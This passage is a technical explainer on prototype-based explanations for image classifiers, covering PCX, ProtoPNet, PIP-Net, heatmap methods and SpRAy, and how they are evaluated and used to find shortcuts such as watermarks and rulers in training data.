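Dreyer and colleagues used eight prototypes for ImageNet's "hen" class and found that an EfficientNet separated brown, white and black hens. A VGG-16's prototypes for "ice bear" separated bears on ice, bears in water and bears against a grey background. For each prototype, they also report the share of training pictures closest to it and its cosine similarity to the class's average vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. A prototype unlike the class average is worth inspecting because it may contain mislabelled pictures or a shortcut.

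The vectors of all classes list the same neurons in the same order, so a user can also compare classes. The VGG-16's prototypes for two birds, the brambling and the robin, have a similarity of 80%. Both prototypes rely on orange-brown colouring. A grey-white spotted texture points to the brambling, and a combination of brown, white and black patches points to the robin.

PCX was at first limited to classifiers. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied it to two networks that analyse drone photographs of a flood, one that outlines the water and one that finds cars. They fitted four prototypes for cars, which turned out to represent white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training samples and had a similarity of −0.98 to the average, so its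 relevances were nearly the reverse of the usual ones. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group.

They also conclude that the model "has developed 4 different strategies" for detecting cars. That goes too far, because they set the number of Gaussians to four, and a fitted mixture normally uses every Gaussian it is given. The layer they analysed is also near the input, where networks pick up colours more easily than objects, which may be why three of the four groups differ mainly in colour.

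### Five measures of quality

Dreyer and colleagues evaluate prototypes with five measures:

- **Faithfulness** tests whether the model depends on the concepts in a prototype. For a given picture, they take the nearest prototype and set its concepts' activations to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant. The score summarises how far the class score falls along the way.
- **Stability** tests whether the prototypes depend on which pictures went into the fit. They fit five prototypes to each of ten subsets of the data, match the prototypes across subsets and compute the cosine similarity of the matched ones.
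- **Sparseness** is higher when a prototype concentrates on few concepts. They compare the absolute values of the prototype with a vector in which all concepts are equal, and a lower cosine similarity means a sparser prototype. On the three flamingo concepts, this similarity is 0.99 for A and 0.86 for B, so B is sparser.
- **Coverage** tests whether predictions go to the right group. They take eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as terriers or snakes, and treat each class as a known strategy. After fitting prototypes to half of the training pictures, they measure how often pictures from the other half go to the right class. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.
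- **Outlier detection** uses the same eight classes and adds pictures from five other classes of the family. The score is the AUROC for telling the two sets apart by their density.

Dreyer and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of computing the concept vectors. They tested the LRP epsilon rule, Input×Gradient and plain activations, along with two other relevance formulas, LRP composite and guided backpropagation. LRP composite uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers but passes on only positive contributions in the convolutional ones. Guided backpropagation is a version of Input×Gradient that blocks negative gradients at each ReLU. The table lists the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over each network's layers. Higher scores are better on every measure.

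| Measure | LRP epsilon | Input×Gradient | LRP composite | Guided backpropagation | Maximum activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 12.0 / 13.0 / 6.0 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 99.3 / 85.9 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
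| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 35.5 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 31.1 / 30.9 / 31.8 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 43.6 / 59.3 / 53.2 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 70.4 / 78.3 / 72.9 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 66.2 / 74.8 / 73.5 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

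The clearest result is that relevance outperforms activation in coverage and outlier detection. In outlier detection, the epsilon rule beats mean activation by 15 points on VGG, 18 on ResNet and almost 23 on EfficientNet, with standard errors of at most half a point. Activation is only modestly better than chance. The epsilon rule and Input×Gradient differ most on EfficientNet, where the epsilon rule is 10 points better in outlier detection and 20 points better in coverage. Later layers generally scored higher, so these averages probably understate how well PCX performs with a well-chosen layer.

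Activations score better only on stability, and this advantage means less than it seems to. Their low sparseness shows that their prototypes are spread fairly evenly over the concepts, and two nearly uniform vectors always have a high cosine similarity. Even a useless method that returned the same uniform vector every time would get a perfect stability score.

Part of the advantage of relevance may come from its dependence on the class being scored, which gives it information about the network's answer as well as the picture. This also helps in practice, because PCX computes relevances for the predicted class. The outlier test also differs from real OOD detection, because the five extra classes are new only to the mixture. The network was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including those five.

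Coverage can be low even when an explanation is accurate. If a network confuses two breeds of terrier, it probably uses similar concepts for both, so good prototypes of its behaviour will be hard to tell apart. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which presents the ProtoScore framework for evaluating prototype explanations, raises the same problem about tests that compare a method's prototypes with known ones. ProtoScore also measures how far adding noise to the data moves the prototypes, which none of the five PCX measures does.

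Heydari and colleagues provide some further evidence that relevance is the better choice. They deleted or inserted concepts in order of importance and measured how the output of the flood and car networks changed. Ranking concepts by activation was only slightly better than a random order, while ranking them by relevance with the epsilon rule was among the best methods. This extends the finding to tasks other than classification, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Lapuschkin helped lead both this study and PCX.

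### How many prototypes to fit

Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes per class improves coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but reduces stability. This makes sense because each prototype then represents a smaller group of pictures, which is more uniform and easier to describe with a few concepts, but whose boundaries depend more on which pictures happen to be in the data.

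Using more prototypes did not significantly change faithfulness. One would expect an increase, since any given picture is more likely to have a prototype close to it. Faithfulness did rise when only the top 10% of concepts were removed. When all the concepts were removed in turn, the broader prototypes seemed to give a better order for the later removals.

Using more prototypes shows a user how the model's predictions vary within a class. For ImageNet's "fireboat" class, a single prototype shows fireboats spraying a little water. Using two and then four prototypes separates predictions for boats with fountains from those for boats without, and shows fountains of different strengths. Predictions for "space shuttle" similarly divide into those for shuttles launching with a tail of fire, standing in exhibitions, and landing.

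There is no agreed way to choose the number. Dreyer and colleagues used one prototype per class to detect OOD inputs, six to examine single predictions and eight to look for problems in ImageNet, and they leave an automatic choice to future work. Scikit-learn offers two possibilities:

- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a mixture for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable number. It finds the true number of Gaussians only if there is a lot of data and the data really come from a Gaussian mixture.
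- A Dirichlet process mixture needs only an upper limit and can leave some Gaussians almost unused. In scikit-learn's example, the data form two clusters and the limit is five. The ordinary mixture uses all five Gaussians, while this version settles on two.

Neither is an obvious solution for PCX. Concept relevances need not be Gaussian, so fitting one oddly shaped group may take several Gaussians. With 512 neurons, a full covariance matrix also has 131,328 separate entries, so BIC would penalise each extra prototype heavily. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the ideal number of Gaussians is also often not well defined in exploratory data analysis.

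A practical alternative is to fit the prototypes several times, using a different number each time, and track how the images are grouped across fits. Lapuschkin (2024), in *From Concepts to Prototypes*, a talk about PCX, recommends this for exploring how a class divides into subclasses. A group that stays together as the number of prototypes rises is probably more meaningful than one that appears at only one number.

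### Gaussian mixtures or k-means

K-means is a simpler way to find groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Unlike a Gaussian mixture, it has no covariance matrices. In the flamingo example, both methods would produce the same assignments of pictures to prototypes, because all the standard deviations are equal. But suppose water varied widely among birds in water while red hardly varied. A mixture could then give little weight to a large deviation in water and much more to a small one in red, whereas k-means would give equal deviations in the two concepts equal weight.

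Dreyer and colleagues used k-means to get starting centres and then fitted the mixture, which let them separate the effect of the new centres from that of the covariances. In outlier detection, k-means scored 69.0 on VGG, 76.7 on ResNet and 77.6 on EfficientNet. Using the mixture's centres with plain distance gave 69.0, 77.0 and 77.7, while the full mixture reached 70.9, 78.8 and 82.8. The improvement came almost entirely from the covariances and was largest when there were few prototypes. For coverage, the new centres and the covariances both helped, adding a total of 0.7, 3.7 and 4.4 points.

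These gains are much smaller than the gain from replacing activations with relevances. Someone who wants prototypes mainly to look at could reasonably use k-means. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) uses it to learn a fixed number of prototypes per class from the features of an already trained network.

### Classes with few pictures

Covariances are hard to estimate from few images. Dreyer and colleagues list this as a limitation of PCX, and in his talk Lapuschkin gives "struggles with small datasets" as its main drawback.

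Two points always lie on a line, so they don't show how the data vary in any other direction. In general, n points vary in at most n − 1 directions, and their estimated variance in all the others is zero. When any direction has zero variance, the covariance matrix has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. The fit can also fail because a Gaussian that shrinks onto a single point becomes infinitely dense there, and the algorithm may converge on this useless solution. According to scikit-learn's documentation, users have to adjust the covariances artificially to prevent this.

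PCX normally has fewer training pictures per prototype than the layer has filters. The bird dataset CUB has only about 30 training pictures for each of its 200 species, while the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 pictures per class, which is enough for one prototype, but dividing them among eight prototypes leaves only about 160 for each.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate harms out-of-distribution detection on text. They trained a language model to sort chatbot requests by intent, using only five examples of each intent, and flagged requests that were far from every class. The model represented each request as 768 numbers. The AUROC was 85.0% with a covariance matrix estimated from 60 requests and 98.9% with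 one estimated from 30,000. The model was the same in both cases, so its features were evidently good enough, and the covariance estimate was limiting detection. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests, so a usable estimate may not need more examples than dimensions.

In practice the extra data would not be available, so Talur and colleagues tried correcting the matrix instead. One correction keeps only the variances and sets all correlations to zero. Another, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix Σ with a simple one in which every direction has the average variance:

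Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a flamingo prototype is computed from a few pictures that all happen to have a red relevance of exactly 0.30, so the red variance is zero, while the water variance is 0.0025. A new picture with a red relevance of 0.31 would be infinitely far away. If these are the only two concepts, the average variance is 0.00125, and setting α = 0.1 raises the red variance to 0.000125. The standard deviation is then about 0.011, so the new picture is less than one standard deviation away.

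On the same chatbot dataset, again with five examples per intent, dropping the correlations raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 93.9%, and shrinkage raised it to 94.4%. On a dataset with 150 intents, and therefore more examples in total, shrinkage gained only half a point with five examples per intent and nothing with ten.

Talur and colleagues also estimate one covariance matrix for all classes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) does the same and adds Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a formula that computes α from the data. PCX gives every prototype its own matrix. Sharing one matrix across CUB would base the estimate on almost 6,000 pictures instead of about 30, but the matrix could no longer represent water varying more among wading flamingos than among close-ups of heads. It is unclear how much PCX would gain from these corrections, since Talur and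 colleagues tested them on text features and not on concept relevances. The problem is also not always serious. In Dreyer and colleagues' OOD tests on CUB, PCX did slightly better on average with covariances than without them.

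## Networks that classify by comparing with learned prototypes

A developer can train a network that classifies by comparing parts of an image with learned prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, instead of summarising a finished network with PCX. A person can then check the prototypes for shortcuts, and an image that matches none of them is probably out of distribution.

### How ProtoPNet works

ProtoPNet starts with the layers of an ordinary convolutional network, which turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell of the grid holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe one area of the photograph. A part prototype is a list of the same length. The network classifies in three steps:

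1. Measure the distance d between each part prototype and each cell, and convert it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
2. For each part prototype, keep only the highest similarity in the grid.
3. For each class, multiply these similarities by the class's weights and add them up. The class with the highest total is the answer.

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2. The similarity falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, so only close matches score high. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing.

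Training needs only class labels and has three stages. In the first, the network learns its layers and ten part prototypes per class together. The training objective rewards correct answers, pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a part prototype of the right class, and pushes the picture's patches away from the part prototypes of other classes. During this stage, each part prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

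Second, the training algorithm replaces each part prototype with the nearest patch from the training pictures of its class. This step, called projection, lets people look at a part prototype, because it now corresponds to a piece of a training picture. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection leaves confident correct answers unchanged if the part prototypes move only a little.

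Third, the algorithm adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. The penalty is meant to prevent reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't have a woodpecker's head".

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and tested it on cropped photographs from the bird dataset CUB. Compared with the same networks without part prototypes, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher.

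### How PIP-Net differs

ProtoPNet's training does not require a part prototype to represent only one thing. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *PIP-Net* with clip-art pictures that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to another if they contain neither. A network could classify them all correctly with a single part prototype that matches both suns and dogs. Someone who was shown only a sun as an example of that prototype would not know that it also matches dogs. A part prototype could likewise match a watermark without the viewer knowing.

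PIP-Net therefore learns its part prototypes before it uses the class labels. The training algorithm makes two versions of each picture, for example with different colours or brightness, and trains the network to assign the same patch in both versions to the same part prototype. The training objective also requires every part prototype to occur somewhere in each batch of pictures, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same prototype.

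PIP-Net also measures matches differently. Each channel of its last convolutional layer is a part prototype, so there is no separate list to compare with. At each position in the picture, a softmax function converts the channels' values into shares that add up to 1, and training pushes nearly the whole share towards one channel. The presence score pᵢ of part prototype i is its largest share anywhere in the picture. The score for a class is

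score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, with no wᵢ below zero

Suppose a dog breed has a weight of 5 for a floppy ear and 3 for a spotted coat. A picture with presence scores of 0.9 for the ear and 0 for the coat gets 4.5 points. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes, in describing PIP-Net, that part prototypes can only add evidence for a class.

Training PIP-Net also sets over 99% of the weights to zero. Built on a ConvNeXt network, PIP-Net used about 495 part prototypes for the 200 bird species in CUB, where ProtoPNet uses 2,000. A typical prediction involved four part prototypes for the predicted species. PIP-Net's accuracy was 84.3%, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, though the underlying networks differed. On 158 ImageNet classes, which are more varied than the bird species, PIP-Net reached 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for that dataset, so the gap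 may shrink.

### The list of part prototypes as a global explanation

The full list of part prototypes and their weights is a global explanation of the network. For a PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog, the list has about 172 entries. The network's answer is a sum over these entries, so a shortcut can affect the answer only by activating at least one of them. In principle, a person could therefore find every shortcut by checking the whole list.

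That works only if people can tell what each entry represents. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, showed 15 people the part prototypes of ten ImageNet classes. Participants guessed the class correctly 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's part prototypes, but rated only 27% of the part prototypes as fully useful for identifying it. Some part prototypes for "snowmobile" showed only background.

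The same researchers trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes in which each class was a combination of three simple shapes. All the part prototypes of one class were on the background, yet test accuracy was high. In a simpler version, where each class had two shapes of its own, both part prototypes of a class showed the same shape. One shape was enough to identify the class, so the network could classify correctly without learning the other.

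A common complaint about part prototypes is that they are redundant. Zhu, Fan and colleagues write in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that they usually focus on repetitive concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net's users often encounter part prototypes with no clear meaning, and proposes letting users adjust the prototypes interactively.

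Chen and colleagues suggest automatically deleting part prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, because such prototypes usually show background. But this rule probably fails to delete the most harmful shortcuts. The patches nearest to a part prototype for the copyright tag would nearly all come from horse pictures, so the prototype would look like a good one for horses.

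### Misleading heatmaps

ProtoPNet shows where a part prototype matches an image by stretching a 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores over it. The resulting map is coarse, since each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. It can also show the match in the wrong place, because each cell's score depends on a much larger area of the image than the cell covers.

In *This looks More Like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet on PASCAL VOC, which includes the horse photographs with copyright tags. One part prototype for "horse" came from a tagged photograph, and its heatmap covered the bottom of the picture. A viewer could not tell whether the network was using the text, the grass around it, or both.

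The researchers' alternative, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), assigns the whole similarity score to the best-matching cell. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell, giving larger shares to those closest to the part prototype, and uses LRP to trace the shares back to the pixels. The PRP map for the horse part prototype highlighted the text.

Their experiment with traffic signs shows how much this can matter. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training data and trained ProtoPNet on the result. None of the ten heatmaps for "stop sign" clearly highlighted the square, but two of them seemed to include part of it. The researchers deleted those two part prototypes and later retrained the final weights. The table gives the share of stop signs that the network classified correctly:

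| Test pictures | Original network | Two part prototypes deleted | Final weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

After the deletion and retraining, accuracy recovered only on pictures with the square, so the remaining eight part prototypes must also have contained information about it. The deletion had seemed to work before the retraining. When only half of the training stop signs had the square, the heatmaps again linked it to two part prototypes. However, PRP maps showed that all ten responded to the square to some degree, and deleting the two left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%.

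Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data instead of deleting part prototypes. They made one PRP map per part prototype for each training picture, then used the maps to cluster the pictures into two groups. With the square on half of the stop signs, their best method for unbalanced data separated marked from unmarked signs with 99.6% accuracy, while SpRAy, which uses one heatmap per picture, reached 54%. With the square on a fifth of the signs, the figures were 94.5% and 75.9%. A person still has to recognise what distinguishes the groups, and cleaning doesn't help if every picture in the class has the shortcut.

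PRP maps aren't always easier to understand. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP highlighted the beak while the part prototype appeared to show the back of the head. They concluded that PRP looks more precise but does not reliably help people identify what matters.

### Removing a shortcut with a person's feedback

Instead of deleting a part prototype, a developer can train the network not to learn it again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, do this with a method called ProtoPDebug:

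1. Show a person the training pictures that most activate each part prototype, with heatmaps.
2. If the person marks a match as a shortcut, cut out the highlighted area and add it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all classes. The person can also mark good matches to keep.
3. Continue training with a penalty for part prototypes that respond to forbidden patches and a reward for those that respond to the patches to keep.
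4. Repeat until the person finds no more shortcuts.

One cut-out can correct the model on many pictures, since a yellow square is irrelevant wherever it appears. To test this, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three out of five bird species, using a different colour for each species. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square and did about as well on test pictures without squares as a ProtoPNet trained without them. Another method, which uses masks to show the relevant pixels in individual pictures, did worse even with a mask for every training picture.

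The improvement was smaller with natural shortcuts. On five bird species chosen because their backgrounds misled ProtoPNet badly, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though the score for one species fell slightly. Correcting one shortcut sometimes exposed another. After the person rejected tree branches for one species, the network learned to use a chain instead. The person accepted all the part prototypes after two rounds of corrections.

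The method also improved a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where the shortcuts came from annotations and the way the images were taken. On X-rays from different collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This is a large gain, but 0.54 is still far too low for diagnosis.

ProtoPDebug also relies on the stretched heatmaps that Gautam and colleagues criticise. If a heatmap highlights the grass beside a copyright tag, the person may forbid the grass instead of the tag. More precise heatmaps might make the corrections more reliable, but Bontempelli and colleagues did not test this.

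### Giving no answer when nothing matches

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which can hide a lack of evidence. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, a softmax turns scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 for three classes into probabilities of 26%, 45% and 29%, so the second class looks fairly likely even though all three scores are low. PIP-Net uses a softmax over classes only in training. Afterwards it reports the raw scores, and a user can treat a picture as unfamiliar if every score is close to zero.

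This works only if the patches of an unfamiliar picture don't match part prototypes that count towards a class. The softmax makes the part-prototype scores at each position sum to one, so those scores must fall on prototypes with zero class weights or be spread thinly over many prototypes. An unfamiliar picture that contains a familiar part can still get a high class score. For example, if a network had learned branches as evidence for a bird species, it could classify a photograph of an empty branch as that species.

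Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net separately on pets, birds and cars, and tested each network on the other two datasets. The table shows the FPR95, with a separate threshold for each class:

| Training data | Pets as OOD | Birds as OOD | Cars as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These are good results, but the datasets are easy to tell apart, and the comparison includes no other detectors. Harder cases appear in the *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023). The network trained on pets gave zero scores to pictures without animals, but it gave a water buffalo a low, non-zero score for a black breed of dog.

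In a preliminary test that included near-OOD pictures, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 150 of the species in CUB and used the distance to the nearest part prototype as the score. The AUROC was 95.8% for photographs of house numbers but only 69.1% for the other 50 bird species. This is unsurprising, because a new species can have a familiar wing or beak, and one close match is enough to make a picture look familiar. A score that considers all the part prototypes together should make new combinations of familiar parts easier to detect.

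### A broader evaluation in 2025

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, July 2025) compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a variant of ProtoPNet whose classes can share part prototypes. The comparison used four datasets and 22 measures of interpretability, and all three models used ResNet-50 as their underlying network.

PIP-Net did best overall. Its accuracy on CUB was 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. A typical bird picture activated 68 of PIP-Net's part prototypes to at least a tenth of the strongest activation, and 1,348 of ProtoPNet's. An explanation with over a thousand parts has too many for a person to check, even if the final step is a simple sum.

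However, part prototypes in all three models often did not match their supposed meaning. The highlighted area in a test picture often seemed to show something different from the nearest training example. A part prototype could look coherent in one picture but correspond to several concepts across the whole test set.

By contrast, Nauta and colleagues had reported a purity of 92% for the original PIP-Net on CUB, meaning that the patches for a part prototype nearly always showed the same body part. But they checked only the ten best-matching patches, while Schlinge and colleagues looked at the whole test set. Someone who inspects only the top matches could therefore miss a shortcut that produces weaker matches.

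On CUB, automatic pruning deleted about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 part prototypes and lowered accuracy by one point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before. PIP-Net's part prototypes also often covered the background on two datasets of animal photographs.

Schlinge and colleagues also tested PRP by adding noise outside the area it highlighted. If PRP's map includes everything that matters, the similarity to the prototype should hardly change. The results were mixed, and PIP-Net came closest to this expectation. None of the models was trained under ideal conditions. PIP-Net had a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual 28 × 28, which probably made its part prototypes less precise.

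### When to build prototypes in

Part prototypes best suit a new classifier whose classes differ in visible parts, such as bird species or car models. The developers must be able to retrain it, and someone who knows the subject has to review the prototypes. PIP-Net is the better starting point because its list of prototypes is shorter and its matches are more consistent. But it records only whether a part is present, so it is a poor choice when classes differ in the number of parts.

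For a network already in use, adding prototypes afterwards with PCX is usually better. This leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. It can also expose a pattern that covers the entire picture, as Dreyer and colleagues found with the carton watermark. A part prototype would show the watermark only as a patch of cardboard with some grey lines, which a reviewer might easily accept as part of the box.

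## Searching concepts and prototypes for shortcuts

A search for shortcuts normally covers one class at a time, because predictions from several classes would mostly group by class. Starting from the concept relevances of a class's training pictures, a person can search in three ways:

1. Read the most relevant concepts of each prototype, looking for any that have nothing to do with the task.
2. Find clusters of predictions far from every prototype, and work out what their pictures have in common.
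3. Find concepts that the model uses differently from the rest, such as a neuron that matters for only a few pictures.

Reading prototypes works best for shortcuts that are common in the class, while the other two methods mostly find rarer ones. All three only identify suspected shortcuts. Showing that the model depends on a suspected feature requires a further test, such as erasing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

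### Reading the prototypes

To examine an ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues fit eight prototypes, pick the two most relevant concepts of each, and tabulate how relevant each concept is to every prototype. A concept that is relevant to only one or two prototypes stands out. For "white wolf", one prototype relied heavily on "fence" concepts, and its pictures showed wolves behind fences. Two prototypes for "tennis ball" relied on dogs, and another on people. One prototype for "bucket" relied on cats. The carton watermark was even easier to find this way, because it was the top concept of its prototype and also appeared on some buckets.

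Some shortcuts come from the training procedure. One prototype for the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German military helmet, showed men in uniform with their heads cropped out of the picture. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which includes random cropping. When the helmet was outside the frame, the network learned to use the uniform instead. Inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed this shortcut, so it makes sense to inspect the augmented pictures too.

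An odd prototype can also point to a labelling error. In the class "tiger cat", meant for a kind of domestic cat, one prototype showed tigers. Leopard Lacewing butterflies appeared under "lacewing", a different insect, and buses under "passenger car", which means a railway carriage. These errors probably arose because ImageNet's creators collected pictures by searching for the class names. A network that recognises these tigers by their stripes is using a sensible feature to predict a wrong label, so the label needs correcting.

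Other prototypes showed poor image quality. In the classes "milk can" and "red-breasted merganser", so many images had low resolution that blur became a relevant concept. Blur is also a shortcut, since the sharpness of a photograph doesn't affect whether it shows a milk can.

### Clustering predictions with SpRAy

The images of cartons with cats in them formed a cluster far from the usual predictions for the carton class. The network was still confident that they showed cartons, so a search for low-confidence predictions would have missed them.

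SpRAy looks for such clusters in heatmaps instead of concept relevances. It clusters the heatmaps rather than the images because a model can give two similar images the same label for different reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues first compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class, then shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the results more robust.

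The next step is to build a similarity graph, in which every heatmap is a point and lines connect similar heatmaps. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, each heatmap is connected only to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the connection between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose each heatmap has only two cells, the lower left corner and the centre. Two horse pictures with copyright tags have the heatmaps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a picture without a tag has (0.1, 0.9). With σ = 0.5, the similarity of the two tagged pictures is 0.96. The similarity of the first tagged picture to the untagged one is only 0.08.

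Spectral clustering then looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. It puts the similarities into a matrix S and computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. If the graph consisted of four unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data the groups are slightly connected, so the eigenvalues might be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and then 0.6. The jump after the fourth, called an eigengap, suggests four clusters.

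The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. Heatmaps from the same group get similar coordinates, so a simple method such as k-means can separate the groups. A person then looks at the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by drawing the coordinates as a two-dimensional map, where a person can see the clusters.

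SpRAy found a shortcut in the neural network that had ignored the copyright tags on horse pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. Large gaps in the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" led them to the cluster. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed substantially.

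Clustering heatmaps works best when a shortcut is always in about the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of skin lesions, some of which include a ruler. Because the rulers vary in position, the heatmaps of these pictures were scattered across the map. When the researchers instead clustered the relevances of neurons in a later layer, the ruler pictures formed a group. Adding up each neuron's relevance over the whole picture, or taking its maximum, removes the information about position.

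Delzer and Bender point out that using a later layer also helps with features that overlap. A colour cast and a background texture can cover the same pixels, so their heatmaps may look identical, but different neurons may respond to them. They still found that SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on shortcuts present in almost every picture of a class.

### Comparing neurons

The relevances of a class can be written as a table with one row per picture and one column per neuron. Clustering predictions compares the rows. Pahde and colleagues also compare the columns, to find neurons that the model uses unlike the others. An invented example for melanoma, a skin cancer, shows the difference:

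| Picture | Dark patch | Ragged edge | Ruler marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Picture 3 is the unusual row, and "ruler marks" is the unusual column. The columns for "dark patch" and "ragged edge" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because both concepts are relevant in the same pictures. The "ruler marks" column has a similarity of only 0.10 to the first and 0.13 to the second.

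When there are hundreds of neurons, Pahde and colleagues draw a map that places neurons with similar columns close together. A person or an outlier-detection algorithm then picks out isolated groups. For melanoma, these groups included neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint. The network used the same ruler neurons when it predicted benign keratosis, a harmless growth.

Comparing neurons may show the shortcut more clearly than a mixed cluster of predictions, because each group of neurons comes with its own example pictures. But it works only if people can recognise the feature in those pictures. An isolated neuron can also represent a rare but medically valid sign, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge the results.

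### Tests on medical data

Pahde and colleagues applied the methods to skin photographs, pictures from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some shortcuts were already in the data, such as pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The researchers also planted a shortcut in one class of each dataset, such as a timestamp on 10% of the digestive-tract pictures that showed disease.

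The table gives results for six of the shortcuts. An "outlying" group is clearly separate from the rest, so a search for outliers would find it.

| Shortcut | Clustering predictions | Comparing neurons | PCX prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black microscope circle, planted in 20% of melanomas | Outlying cluster | Outlying group | Own prototype |
| Timestamp, planted in 10% of disease pictures | Outlying cluster | Group, not clearly outlying | Own prototype |
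| Extra brightness, planted in 10% of enlarged-heart X-rays | Outlying cluster | Not found | Own prototype |
| ECG noise, planted in 50% of one class | Cluster, not outlying | Outlying group | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker, already in the X-rays | Outlying cluster | Outlying group | No clear prototype |
| Insertion tube, already in the digestive-tract pictures | Cluster, not outlying | Group, not clearly outlying | Own prototype |

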